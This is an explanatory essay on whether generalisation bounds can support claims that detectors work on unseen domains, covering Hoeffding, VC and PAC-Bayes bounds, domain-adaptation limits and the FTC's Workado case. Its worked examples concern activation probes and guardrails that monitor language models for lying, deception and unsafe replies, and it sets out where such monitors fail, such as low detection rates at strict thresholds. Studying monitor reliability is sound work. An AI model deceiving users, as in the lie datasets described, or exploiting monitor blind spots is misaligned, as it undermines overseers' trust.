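# Generalisation bounds and the claim that a detector works on unseen domains

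## What a cross-domain detection claim asserts

A detector is a classifier that flags one kind of item, such as synthetic images, text written by a language model, or lies told by one. Developers train it on labelled examples and then run it on unlabelled items. The training examples come from particular sources, such as a few image generators, while the unlabelled items often come from other sources. Statistical learning theory studies when success on a sample supports a conclusion about examples outside it. Its best-known results are generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a classifier's error on new data that hold with a stated probability.

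Makers of detectors often claim that a detector trained on several kinds of material will also work on kinds that were not in its training data, and some sell products on that basis. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, filed a complaint against Workado, a company whose detector sorts human from machine-written text. Workado had advertised over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). The agency alleged that the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing copy. It cited tests in which the model correctly classified about 53 percent of non-academic machine-written text. The case ended in a settlement. The final order, which Mondaq dates to August 28, 2025, bars Workado from advertising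 the effectiveness of such products without "competent and reliable evidence", in the FTC's words. What evidence would be good enough depends on what the claim asserts.

### The detector, its domain and its errors

A linear probe for lies scores text using a language model's activations, the list of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers. The list at one layer, h, might have 4,096 entries. The probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(wᵀh + b), where w holds the 4,096 weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use this form as their baseline in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, and by default count a response as a lie if it scores above 0.5. Training sets the 4,097 adjustable numbers, w and b, so that lies in a labelled sample score high and honest responses score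 low. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are themselves language models.

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines a domain as a probability distribution over labelled examples. For the probe, each example is a response labelled as a lie or as honest. One of the test sets of Moustafa and colleagues contains conversations in which a model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human. Another contains conversations in which a model instructed to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it. Each set, including its honest responses, is a sample from a different domain.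 Two domains can differ in their inputs, in the labels that go with the same inputs, or only in how common lies are.

The true error of a classifier f on a domain, written R(f), is the probability that f mislabels an example drawn at random from that domain. Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows the domain's exact distribution. Developers can instead compute the measured error R̂(f), the share of n labelled sample examples that f mislabels.

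Both quantities lump two kinds of mistake together. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that the probe flags, and the detection rate is the share of lies that it flags. If lies make up a fraction π of the domain, then

R(f) = π · (1 − detection rate) + (1 − π) · false-positive rate.

When π is 1 percent, a probe that flags nothing has an error of only 1 percent, even though it misses every positive case. The 53 percent in the Workado case was measured on machine-written text, so it amounts to a detection rate, and the FTC's notice doesn't include a false-positive rate.

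An operating point is a threshold together with the two rates it produces. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) illustrates the trade-off with a doctor who predicts heart disease from cholesterol alone, whenever the level is above a cut-off. Because the cholesterol levels of healthy people and future patients overlap, any cut-off misclassifies some people, and moving it reduces the errors in one group but increases them in the other.

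Research papers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which requires no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the threshold that matters. Suppose 2 percent of honest responses score above every lie and the other 98 percent score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but holding false positives to 1 percent puts the threshold among those high-scoring honest responses, so the detector catches no lies. Real probes can come fairly close to this. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report one with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught 18.9 percent of deceptive runs at a threshold calibrated to 1 percent false positives per neutral turn.

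If every score is higher by the same amount in a new domain than in the old one, the ranking of lies and honest responses does not change, so the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rises. A probe may therefore keep its AUROC in the new domain while the threshold its developers chose on the old one flags a large share of honest responses.

### From a sample to the domain behind it

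Learning theorists use "probably approximately correct" (PAC) statements to describe how many examples are needed before the measured error can be trusted. A PAC statement has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the error is at most ε". Here ε is the error one is willing to tolerate, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of drawing a misleading sample. The sample complexity m(ε, δ) is the number of examples that suffices for the statement to hold.

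The formal definition in *The VC-dimension and point configurations in ℝᵈ* (2025) requires one such number to work for every distribution and every true labelling rule. It assumes realisability, which means that some classifier under consideration makes no mistakes. Where realisability is doubtful, as it surely is for lies, the PAC statement is instead that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within ε of the true error. In both versions, the sample and the future examples come from the same distribution.

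The simplest case is a single classifier f, fixed before looking at the data. Let ξᵢ equal 1 if f mislabels example i and 0 otherwise. If the n examples are drawn independently from the domain, the ξᵢ are independent and each equals 1 with probability R(f), the true error rate of f on that domain. The measured error is the average of the ξᵢ, and the Hoeffding bound limits how far this average is likely to be from R(f).

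1. Pick any number s > 0. The event R̂(f) − R(f) ≥ ε is the same event as exp(s · Σ(ξᵢ − R(f))) ≥ exp(snε).
2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The probability of the event is therefore at most exp(−snε) times the mean of the exponential on the left. Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of n equal factors, one per example.
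3. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), by a lemma of Hoeffding's that holds for any variable confined to an interval of length 1. The probability is then at most exp(−snε + ns²/8).
4. The choice s = 4ε makes this expression smallest and gives exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers deviations in the other direction, which doubles the total.

The result is

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Estimating the error to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes 738 examples, and estimating it to within 1 point takes 18,445. The formula doesn't depend on the 4,096 activations or anything else about how the probe was built. The same counts apply to estimating the detection rate from lies alone or the false-positive rate from honest examples alone.

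The bound rests on two conditions, both of which detector builders can easily break. One is independence. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, mention drug discovery, where chemists hand-pick the few compounds they test, so the results are not a random sample of compounds. Examples of lies have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues had few real cases of some kinds of deception, so they added training dialogues that a language model wrote from 12 scenario templates. This is sensible, but dialogues from the same template resemble one another, so the number of dialogues overstates n.

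The other condition is that the classifier was fixed in advance. Training violates this condition because it selects the probe for doing well on the sample. In an extreme example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label −1 below one half and +1 from there up. A classifier stores every training point with its label and answers +1 everywhere else. Its error on the training sample is zero, but its true error is one half, the same as guessing.

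### Hypothesis classes and the VC dimension

The usual remedy is to bound the gap for every classifier that training could have picked, a set called the hypothesis class. For the probe, this class contains every setting of the 4,096 weights and the constant. If a class had only M members, the probability that at least one has a gap of ε or more would be at most the sum of the individual bounds, 2M · exp(−2nε²). The required n grows only with the logarithm of M, so having ten thousand candidate classifiers raises the number of examples needed from 738 to 2,580.

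The probe's weights vary continuously, though, so its class is infinite and the sum is of no use. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting patterns of labels instead of classifiers. Even an infinite class can produce only finitely many patterns on a finite set of points, at most 2ⁿ on n points and often far fewer. The VC dimension, named after them, summarises this count as a single number, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

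For example, a straight line in the plane can classify points by giving each side a different label. Three points that do not lie on one line can be labelled in eight ways, and for each of them some line puts the two labels on opposite sides. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from those three. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of the points fall on a line, no line separates the middle one from the other two. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which at least one arrangement allows every labelling, so for lines in the plane it is 3.

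Redko and colleagues note that linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, so the probe's is 4,097. The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable values for linear classifiers, but not in general. The same survey mentions a class built from sine waves that has one adjustable value and an infinite VC dimension.

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The dimension also sets the price. In the realisable case, according to *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019), the sample complexity lies between

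(α₁/ε) · (VC + ln(1/δ)) and (α₂/ε) · (VC · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)),

where α₁ and α₂ are constants. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one. No training method, however clever, can promise success on every distribution with a number of examples much smaller than the VC dimension.

The probe's weights can be set to fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 responses whose activations are in general position (no special alignments among them). Developers can train such probes on tens to hundreds of examples, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026). A perfect fit to a few hundred training examples is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the probe has picked up anything about lying.

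### Three questions about new data

The discussion so far has covered only one domain. People who say that a detector "generalises" may mean any of three situations, and evidence about one does not apply to the others without further assumptions.

"Unseen data" sometimes means new examples from the domain that supplied the training data. All the bounds above apply to this setting. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list among its assumptions that the distribution does not change over time.

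Sometimes the claim refers to one other domain that the developers can name and sample. In an example of Kouw and Loog's, a hospital installs a new MRI scanner whose images look different from those used to train the diagnostic software. The hospital has plenty of images from the new scanner, even if no radiologist has annotated them yet, so it can measure how far they differ from the old ones. It can also pay for a few hundred annotations, and the Hoeffding bound then applies directly to the software as it stands, without any theory about scanners. Most research on changes of domain deals with this situation because, according to Kouw and Loog, generalising to wider populations is "perhaps too ambitious".

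Developers sometimes use "unseen domains" to mean domains that nobody has seen, such as the output of next year's image generators or a kind of lie that no researcher has thought to elicit. There is no sample to measure or annotate. The developers have only their training domains and some assumption about how domains arise, for instance that past and future ones are random draws from a common distribution. Under that assumption, the number of training domains matters separately from the number of examples. Ten thousand lies from five situations count as a sample of five domains. "Works" also becomes ambiguous, since it could mean that the detector works on every future domain, on most of them, or on average across them, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

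Checkervarty's experiments suggest how much knowledge of the new domain can help a detector. One of the probes monitors whether a reply follows the user's instruction. When language models wrote its training conversations from only a definition of the concept, with no description of the test domains, its mean AUROC on those domains was 0.71 at the largest training size. Probes of the same design trained on samples from the test domains reached 0.98. The gap is probably wider than usual, because this was the concept where training on one kind of conversation helped least with the others.

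### The argument in five premises

Claims about unseen domains seldom come with their argument written out. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The detector's measured error is low on the training domains.
2. Its true error on those domains is close to its measured error.
3. The new domain is related to the training domains in a stated way.
4. The training domains are numerous and varied enough for the hypothesis class in use.
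5. The average score that the developers report implies acceptable false-positive and detection rates at the operating point.

The conclusion is that the detector will work on the new domain, at that operating point.

In practice, engineers may simply test the detector on a new domain instead of reasoning this way. A labelled sample from that domain makes premises 1 to 4 unnecessary, and premise 5 as well if the developers measure the two rates directly. But the claim on the label is usually about domains they haven't tested, and for those it still depends on premises 3 and 4.

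McKenzie and colleagues used synthetic examples written by GPT-4o to train probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, those in which a model's output might lead to significant harm. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use, and reported "robust generalization to diverse, out-of-distribution, real-world data".

Premise 1 is documented, but it is weak evidence on its own because models can also fit random labels. The mathematics above applies to Premise 2. Developers can support it with a bound based on the size of the hypothesis class, or they can test the finished probe on held-out examples from the training domains and apply the Hoeffding bound. The second method is much easier, but its guarantee doesn't cover any other domain.

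No amount of data from the training domains can establish premise 3, unlike the first two premises. Everything the developers have measured is compatible with a domain in which honest responses have the activations that lies had in training, and lies have those of honest responses. The probe would get nearly every response there wrong. Ruling out such domains requires an assumption that the rule linking activations to labels stays the same, that the domains differ only a little in ways the probe can register, or that they come from a common source. The FTC's allegation against Workado was in effect that this premise failed between academic and marketing prose. McKenzie and colleagues offer evidence for the premise from outside datasets, two of which supplied no development data and so played no part in the choice of probe. Success on these datasets shows that the relation between activations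 and labels held there, but whether it holds in another domain depends on how that domain resembles them.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the class and, it seems, on the concept, so ten training domains might be more than enough for one detector and too few for another. A richer class can fit more accidental features of the training domains, so it needs more domains to rule them out. Checkervarty removed from the training data all conversations of the kind used in a given test. Training on the remaining kinds gave 95 percent of the full set's improvement for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for instruction-following.

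Premise 5 connects the theory, which mostly concerns average error, with what a user of the detector experiences. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, but on the test datasets no probe detected more than 43 percent of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Whether that detection rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. They judge it too low for a monitor whose false alarms reach users directly, but consider probes promising as a first filter, where a false alarm only leads to a second check by a more expensive model.

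## Why bounds are loose even without a change of domain

According to premise 2, the detector's true error on its training domains is close to its measured error. But training can make the measured error much lower than the true error, because it selects a probe for its performance on the sample.

Suppose a developer draws the weights of 1,000 probes at random, and each probe is right half the time. On 100 labelled responses, each has a 0.18 percent chance of getting 65 or more right. If their mistakes are independent, there is about an 83 percent chance that at least one does. A developer who keeps the best of the thousand will probably report an error of 35 percent or less for a probe whose true error is 50 percent. The Hoeffding bound holds for each probe taken alone, but it doesn't apply to the best of the thousand because that probe wasn't fixed in advance.

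### One bound for every classifier

When measured error is close to true error for every classifier in the hypothesis class at once, learning theorists speak of uniform convergence. For a class of M classifiers, it follows from adding up the individual Hoeffding bounds, a step known as the union bound. A detector that does better than measured is no cause for concern, so it is enough to count deviations in the other direction, and the total is M · exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

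R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Some detectors consist of a written instruction to a language model, and these form a finite class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible instructions of 100 tokens, so ln M is about 1,082. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.23, whichever instruction the developers choose. With 500 examples it is 1.04. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the general point that the number of possible prompts can make such bounds vacuous, meaning no better than what was already known, when data are scarce. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 1.04 rules out nothing. Where half the items are positive, even a limit of 0.5 is of little use, because a coin toss achieves it.

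The probe's class is infinite, so the VC bound counts patterns of labels instead. In outline:

1. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same domain. If a classifier's measured error on the real sample is off by ε, its measured errors on the two samples probably differ by at least ε/2, because the second one is probably close to the truth. The unknown true error has now dropped out, at the cost of a factor of 2 in the probability.
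2. What remains depends only on how the class labels 2n points. A class with VC dimension d can label them in at most (2en/d)ᵈ ways, where e is 2.718, provided that 2n is at least d. For this purpose the class is finite.
3. For each of these patterns, chance alone decides which examples fall into which sample. By the Hoeffding argument, the two measured errors differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−nε²/8).
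4. The union bound over all patterns gives a total of 4 · (2en/d)ᵈ · exp(−nε²/8). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin

√((8/n) · (d · ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))).

The probe has d = 4,097. With 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm ln(2en/d) is about 2.59, the bracket is about 10,600, and the margin is 2.9, so the bound is vacuous. The margin falls below 1 only at about 180,000 examples and reaches 0.05 at about 160 million.

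Testing a finished probe takes far fewer examples. If the developers train on 9,400 of their examples and keep 600 for a single test, the Hoeffding margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.05. The earlier count of 738 was higher because it limited deviations in both directions. The VC bound requires more examples for the same kind of probe because it also covers every other probe that training might have returned.

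### What a worst-case bound means

The true gap can't be larger than 1, so part of the 2.9 is slack in the derivation. But at n = 4,097, no proof could bring a margin computed only from the class, n and δ below 0.5. Such a margin has to hold even when all labels are coin tosses, and the probe can then fit 4,097 responses in general position perfectly while getting half of all new responses wrong.

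Real labels for lies are not random, but the formula does not account for this. It gives the same 2.9 for a probe with a true error of 1 percent as for one that guesses. A vacuous bound is therefore no evidence that a detector is bad, and the developers must find out some other way whether it works.

Neural networks can easily fit random labels in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, first with the true labels and then with random ones. One network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75 percent with true labels and 9.78 percent, about chance level, with random ones. Any bound computed only from the architecture and the number of examples,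 which were the same in both cases, must therefore allow for a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy, even though the gap with true labels was 14. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, another network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels undercut what researchers had often assumed, that large networks generalise because training confines them to an effectively simple class. If the class were effectively simple, the gap between training and true error would have to be small even for random labels. Since true error is high on random labels, training error would have been high too, but it was close to zero.

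### Where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the classical approach can fail even when the set of classifiers is narrowed as far as possible. This narrowing discards the classifiers that training never returns on real data, including the networks that memorised random labels.

They trained networks on more and more images of handwritten digits and found that the test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. Over the same range, several published bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as m^0.68, so the guarantees weakened as the networks improved. The bounds behaved better when training processed the images in larger batches.

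The classifier in the proof is linear, like the probe. Each example has a label y, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two blocks of inputs. The signal block is 2y · u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise block is D Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step in the direction that raises the scores of the correct labels.

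1. After this step, the signal weights are 2m · u. The noise weights are the sum of all the training examples' noise blocks, each multiplied by its label.
2. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score for the correct label. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32 · √(m/D). If D is 1,000 times m, that is about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
3. On a training example, the noise block meets its own copy inside the weights, which adds about 32 to the correct side.
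4. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and the label alone. The noise counts against the correct label by about 32, which overwhelms the 4 from the signal. The classifier gets every one of these altered examples wrong.
5. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the altered sample was exactly as likely to turn up as the original.
6. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ, but it must ignore the same set for all classifiers. If δ is at most 1/4, the original sample or its altered twin falls into that set at most half the time. When D is large enough, the remaining requirements, accuracy on new data and complete failure on the twin, almost always hold. Some sample therefore meets all the conditions at once: neither it nor its twin is in the ignored set, its classifier has a true error below ε,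 and that classifier's measured error on the twin is 1.
7. The bound has to cover this classifier together with this twin, so it is at least 1 − ε.

The bound can be nearly vacuous even when every classifier left in the pruned class has a true error below ε, because it must hold for every pairing of a classifier with a sample. Some of these pairings match an otherwise harmless sample with a particular classifier that does very badly on it.

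Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell whether a point in 1,000 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

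The result covers only bounds on the gap in both directions, which are what existing techniques deliver, and would not apply to a purely one-sided method if somebody found one. It also does not rule out that uniform convergence works when developers penalise large weights during training. Nor does it contradict the theorem that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Deception probes trained on a hundred examples do have many more weights than examples, but the ratio is about 40 to 1, far below the 1,000 to 1 used above.

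### Paying only for the classifier that training found

In this linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves an equally good classifier with very few adjustable values, so an ordinary bound works for it. This suggests making the margin depend on how simple the chosen classifier is rather than on how large the class is.

The union bound above allots the same share of δ to each of the M classifiers. The shares can be unequal. Before seeing the data, the developers give each classifier f a weight P(f), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and accept a failure probability of δ · P(f) for it. The same derivation then gives, for all f at once,

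R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The function P is called the prior. If training ends at a classifier with a high prior weight, the margin is small, even if the class contains a huge number of others. Compression bounds choose P(f) = 2^−L(f), where L(f) is the length in bits of a file that a program, also fixed in advance, can turn back into f. Then ln(1/P(f)) is L(f) · ln 2, so a classifier that compresses to a shorter file has a smaller margin.

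Storing each of the probe's 4,097 numbers in 16 bits gives a file of 65,552 bits. With 10,000 examples the margin is 1.5, so the bound is still vacuous. If the developers round every number to one of two values, the file shrinks to 4,097 bits and the margin to 0.38. But R̂(f) must then be the measured error of the rounded probe, which may well be higher than the original's.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single classifier to a probability distribution Q over classifiers, from which the detector draws a fresh one for each prediction. In the version used by Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q at once,

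kl(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Here R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the average measured and true errors of classifiers drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. The lower-case kl is the same measure applied to two error rates, kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The limit on R(Q) is the largest value that satisfies the inequality.

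Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then widened Q around the trained weights as far as they could without losing much accuracy. A network with 471,000 adjustable values had a KL term of 5,144 and an average training error of 0.028, so the inequality limits its true error to 0.161. The best known upper limit on the same network's VC dimension was 26 million, hundreds of times the number of images. When they trained a network on random labels, which left nothing to learn, the KL term rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous, as it should. The VC dimension is the same for the true labels and the random ones.

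### Bounds beside measured errors

Later work brought such bounds to larger models, mostly by describing the model more compactly or counting more data points. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds at that scale by compressing a network after ordinary training, but described them as "far from tight". The compressed network would have had to be about ten times smaller to give a sharp bound.

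Language models were harder to bound because only whole documents are independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The first non-vacuous bounds for language models covered only compressed variants of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents, and one training set had 1.2 trillion tokens. Because tokens within a document depend on one another, the researchers compared the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, for which a version of the Hoeffding argument still holds. This produced non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

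These bounds support a weaker conclusion. They limit the average loss if someone redrew each next token but left the preceding text as it was in the training set. They do not cover new preceding text, even from the same distribution, whereas a detector's users need a bound that covers new items.

Finzi and colleagues bounded the same quantity with a sharper inequality. For a typical case, with 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimated a margin of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The largest part, 1.2 nats, comes from the size of the compressed model. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the upper bound on the loss is about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing evenly among about 45. Guessing evenly among all 50,000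 would give a loss of about 11 nats.

Bounds published in 2026 vary greatly in tightness. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of active features in a model's internal representation instead of its parameters. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is only slightly better than random guessing with 200,000 calibration samples, and is vacuous with 32,000. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) places its prior on data distributions instead of weights, so its bound does not depend on the number of parameters. On handwritten digits, that bound is still about ten times the measured error.

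*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) contains the results closest to the claims of detector builders. Its classifiers are guardrail models, language models that flag unsafe replies by other models. Lamb, Torr and Rudner start from an existing guardrail and train only an adaptor, a small set of numbers that modifies its weights. The original guardrail is fixed beforehand, so only the adaptor counts towards the file length. With one 2-bit number per layer and a single shared scale, the core of the description takes 80 bits for a guardrail with 8 billion parameters.

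| Work | What the bound limits | Bound | Measured value | Vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, six networks | Error with randomly perturbed weights, two groups of digits | 0.161–0.223 | 0.032–0.035 (test) | 1 |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical values | Loss on redrawn next tokens after training text, in nats | about 3.8 | about 2 (training) | about 11 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, GPT-2 Small | Next-token loss, in bits | 14.84 | 7.37 (empirical) | 15.62 |
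| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, deep convolutional networks | Error on handwritten digits | 0.088–0.094 | 0.008–0.010 (test) | 1 |
| Lamb and colleagues, 300,567 examples | Error of one compressed guardrail on the BeaverTails benchmark | 0.169 | 0.162 (test) | 1 |
| Lamb and colleagues, 792 examples | Error of one compressed guardrail on the Egida benchmark | 0.360 | 0.158 (test) | 1 |

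The BeaverTails figure shows that a bound computed from training data can be tight for a real safety classifier, but the classifier had to be deliberately restricted. Lamb and colleagues also trained the same guardrail with standard LoRA, the usual method, which adjusts many more parameters. Its test error was lower, at 0.141, but the bound was vacuous, as it was for standard LoRA on every model and benchmark they tried.

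It also required a good starting point. *Information on trajectories* (2026) isolates this effect for the weights of a network's last linear layer, which works much like a probe. The bound was 41.7 with a prior centred on zero and 0.153 with a prior centred on already trained weights, while the held-out error was 0.078 in both cases. Such a bound is valid only if the prior does not depend on the sample used to certify the classifier. The original guardrail must also be independent of that sample, which developers may find hard to verify if they use public benchmarks that could have been in its training data.

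Researchers disagree about how much the tight bounds explain. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that compressibility alone explains many of the ways in which networks generalise. *Position* (2025), an audit of such measures, objects that the compressed network often has a much larger training error than the original, so the bound may reflect how good the compression scheme is rather than why the original works. The audit also found that the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set. Whichever side is right, someone who deploys the compressed classifier itself can rely on a valid bound.

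For that purpose, though, the main alternative is a plain test on examples held out of training. Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with bounds computed from such tests. On the two small benchmarks, of 792 and 1,344 examples, the held-out bound was tighter once they held out about 10 percent of the data. On a benchmark of about 29,000 examples, 1 percent was enough. They argue for PAC-Bayes on the grounds that labelled safety data are scarce and every example held out is lost to training, and that a held-out test doesn't show which properties of a classifier make it generalise. Both points are fair, but neither helps a developer who has a few hundred examples to spare. Some newer certificates also use held-out data. The one in *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) combines held-out error with measures of agreement and stability, and doesn't use a parameter count.

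Whether developers support premise 2 with a test or a certificate of this kind, the result limits only the average error. If half the items are harmless, an average error of at most 0.169 allows a false-positive rate of up to 34 percent.

Neither route gives a bound that holds outside the distribution the examples came from. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues hold for one fixed generator of replies and one distribution of prompts. If the generator's weights, sampling settings or system prompt change, or the mix of prompts does, the guarantee no longer holds and must be recomputed on new data. Some PAC-Bayes bounds do cover two domains, but they need an extra term for how much the domains differ.

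## Bounds for one training domain and one new domain

Premise 3 requires the new domain to be related to the training domains in a stated way. This is easiest to examine with one training domain, the source, and one new domain, the target, that the developers can name and sample. Suppose they trained the probe on conversations in which a model lies about itself and want to run it on conversations in which a model hides a user's gender. They have thousands of unlabelled target transcripts. They can measure the probe's error on the source, Rₛ(f), and want an upper bound on its error on the target, Rₜ(f).

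### Source error, divergence and joint error

The standard limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every classifier f in the hypothesis class,

Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + Δ/2 + λ.

For two classifiers f and g, let Dₛ(f, g) be the probability that they give different answers on a random source item, and Dₜ(f, g) the same probability for a random target item. The divergence between the domains, Δ, is twice the largest gap between Dₛ(f, g) and Dₜ(f, g) over all pairs in the class, so it lies between 0 and 2. The joint error, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in the class achieves.

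The proof is short. Let g be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. If f is wrong about a target item, then either g is wrong about it too or f and g disagree. Therefore Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₜ(g) + Dₜ(f, g).
2. By the definition of Δ, Dₜ(f, g) ≤ Dₛ(f, g) + Δ/2.
3. If f and g disagree about a source item, one of them is wrong, because there are only two labels. Therefore Dₛ(f, g) ≤ Rₛ(f) + Rₛ(g).
4. Together these give Rₜ(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + Δ/2 + Rₛ(g) + Rₜ(g), and the last two terms add up to λ.

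Developers can estimate Δ from unlabelled transcripts, because whether two classifiers disagree about an item doesn't depend on its true label. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also give a bound that uses the total variation distance (TV) in place of Δ. The TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of items. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. TV is less useful here because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences that no classifier in the class could detect.

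### Estimating the divergence

Developers can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell the two domains apart. They label every source transcript 0 and every target transcript 1, whether or not it contains a lie. If this domain classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of source and target transcripts, half the divergence is about 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50 percent gives 0 and 95 percent gives 0.9. At 95 percent, the bound on target error for a probe with a source error of 2 percent is at least 0.92, even if λ is zero.

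This calculation uses regions that a single classifier flags, whereas Δ is defined over regions where two classifiers disagree. The probe's class includes a classifier that flags nothing, so the region that any other classifier flags is exactly the region where the two disagree. Δ/2 is therefore at least as large as the calculated value.

A domain classifier would probably be right nearly every time on the two kinds of conversation above, because their topics differ, but this need not affect the probe's accuracy. Suppose one entry of the activations is positive for lies and negative for honest responses in both domains, while another is negative throughout the source and positive throughout the target. A probe that uses only the first entry makes no mistakes in either domain. But a domain classifier can separate the domains perfectly using only the second entry, so Δ/2 is 1 and the bound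 is vacuous. This happens because Δ is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers in the class, including pairs that differ only about the topic, which the developers don't intend to deploy.

The bound is useful only if the domains are almost indistinguishable. With a source error of 2 percent and λ at zero, the bound stays below 15 percent only if the best domain classifier is less than 56.5 percent accurate.

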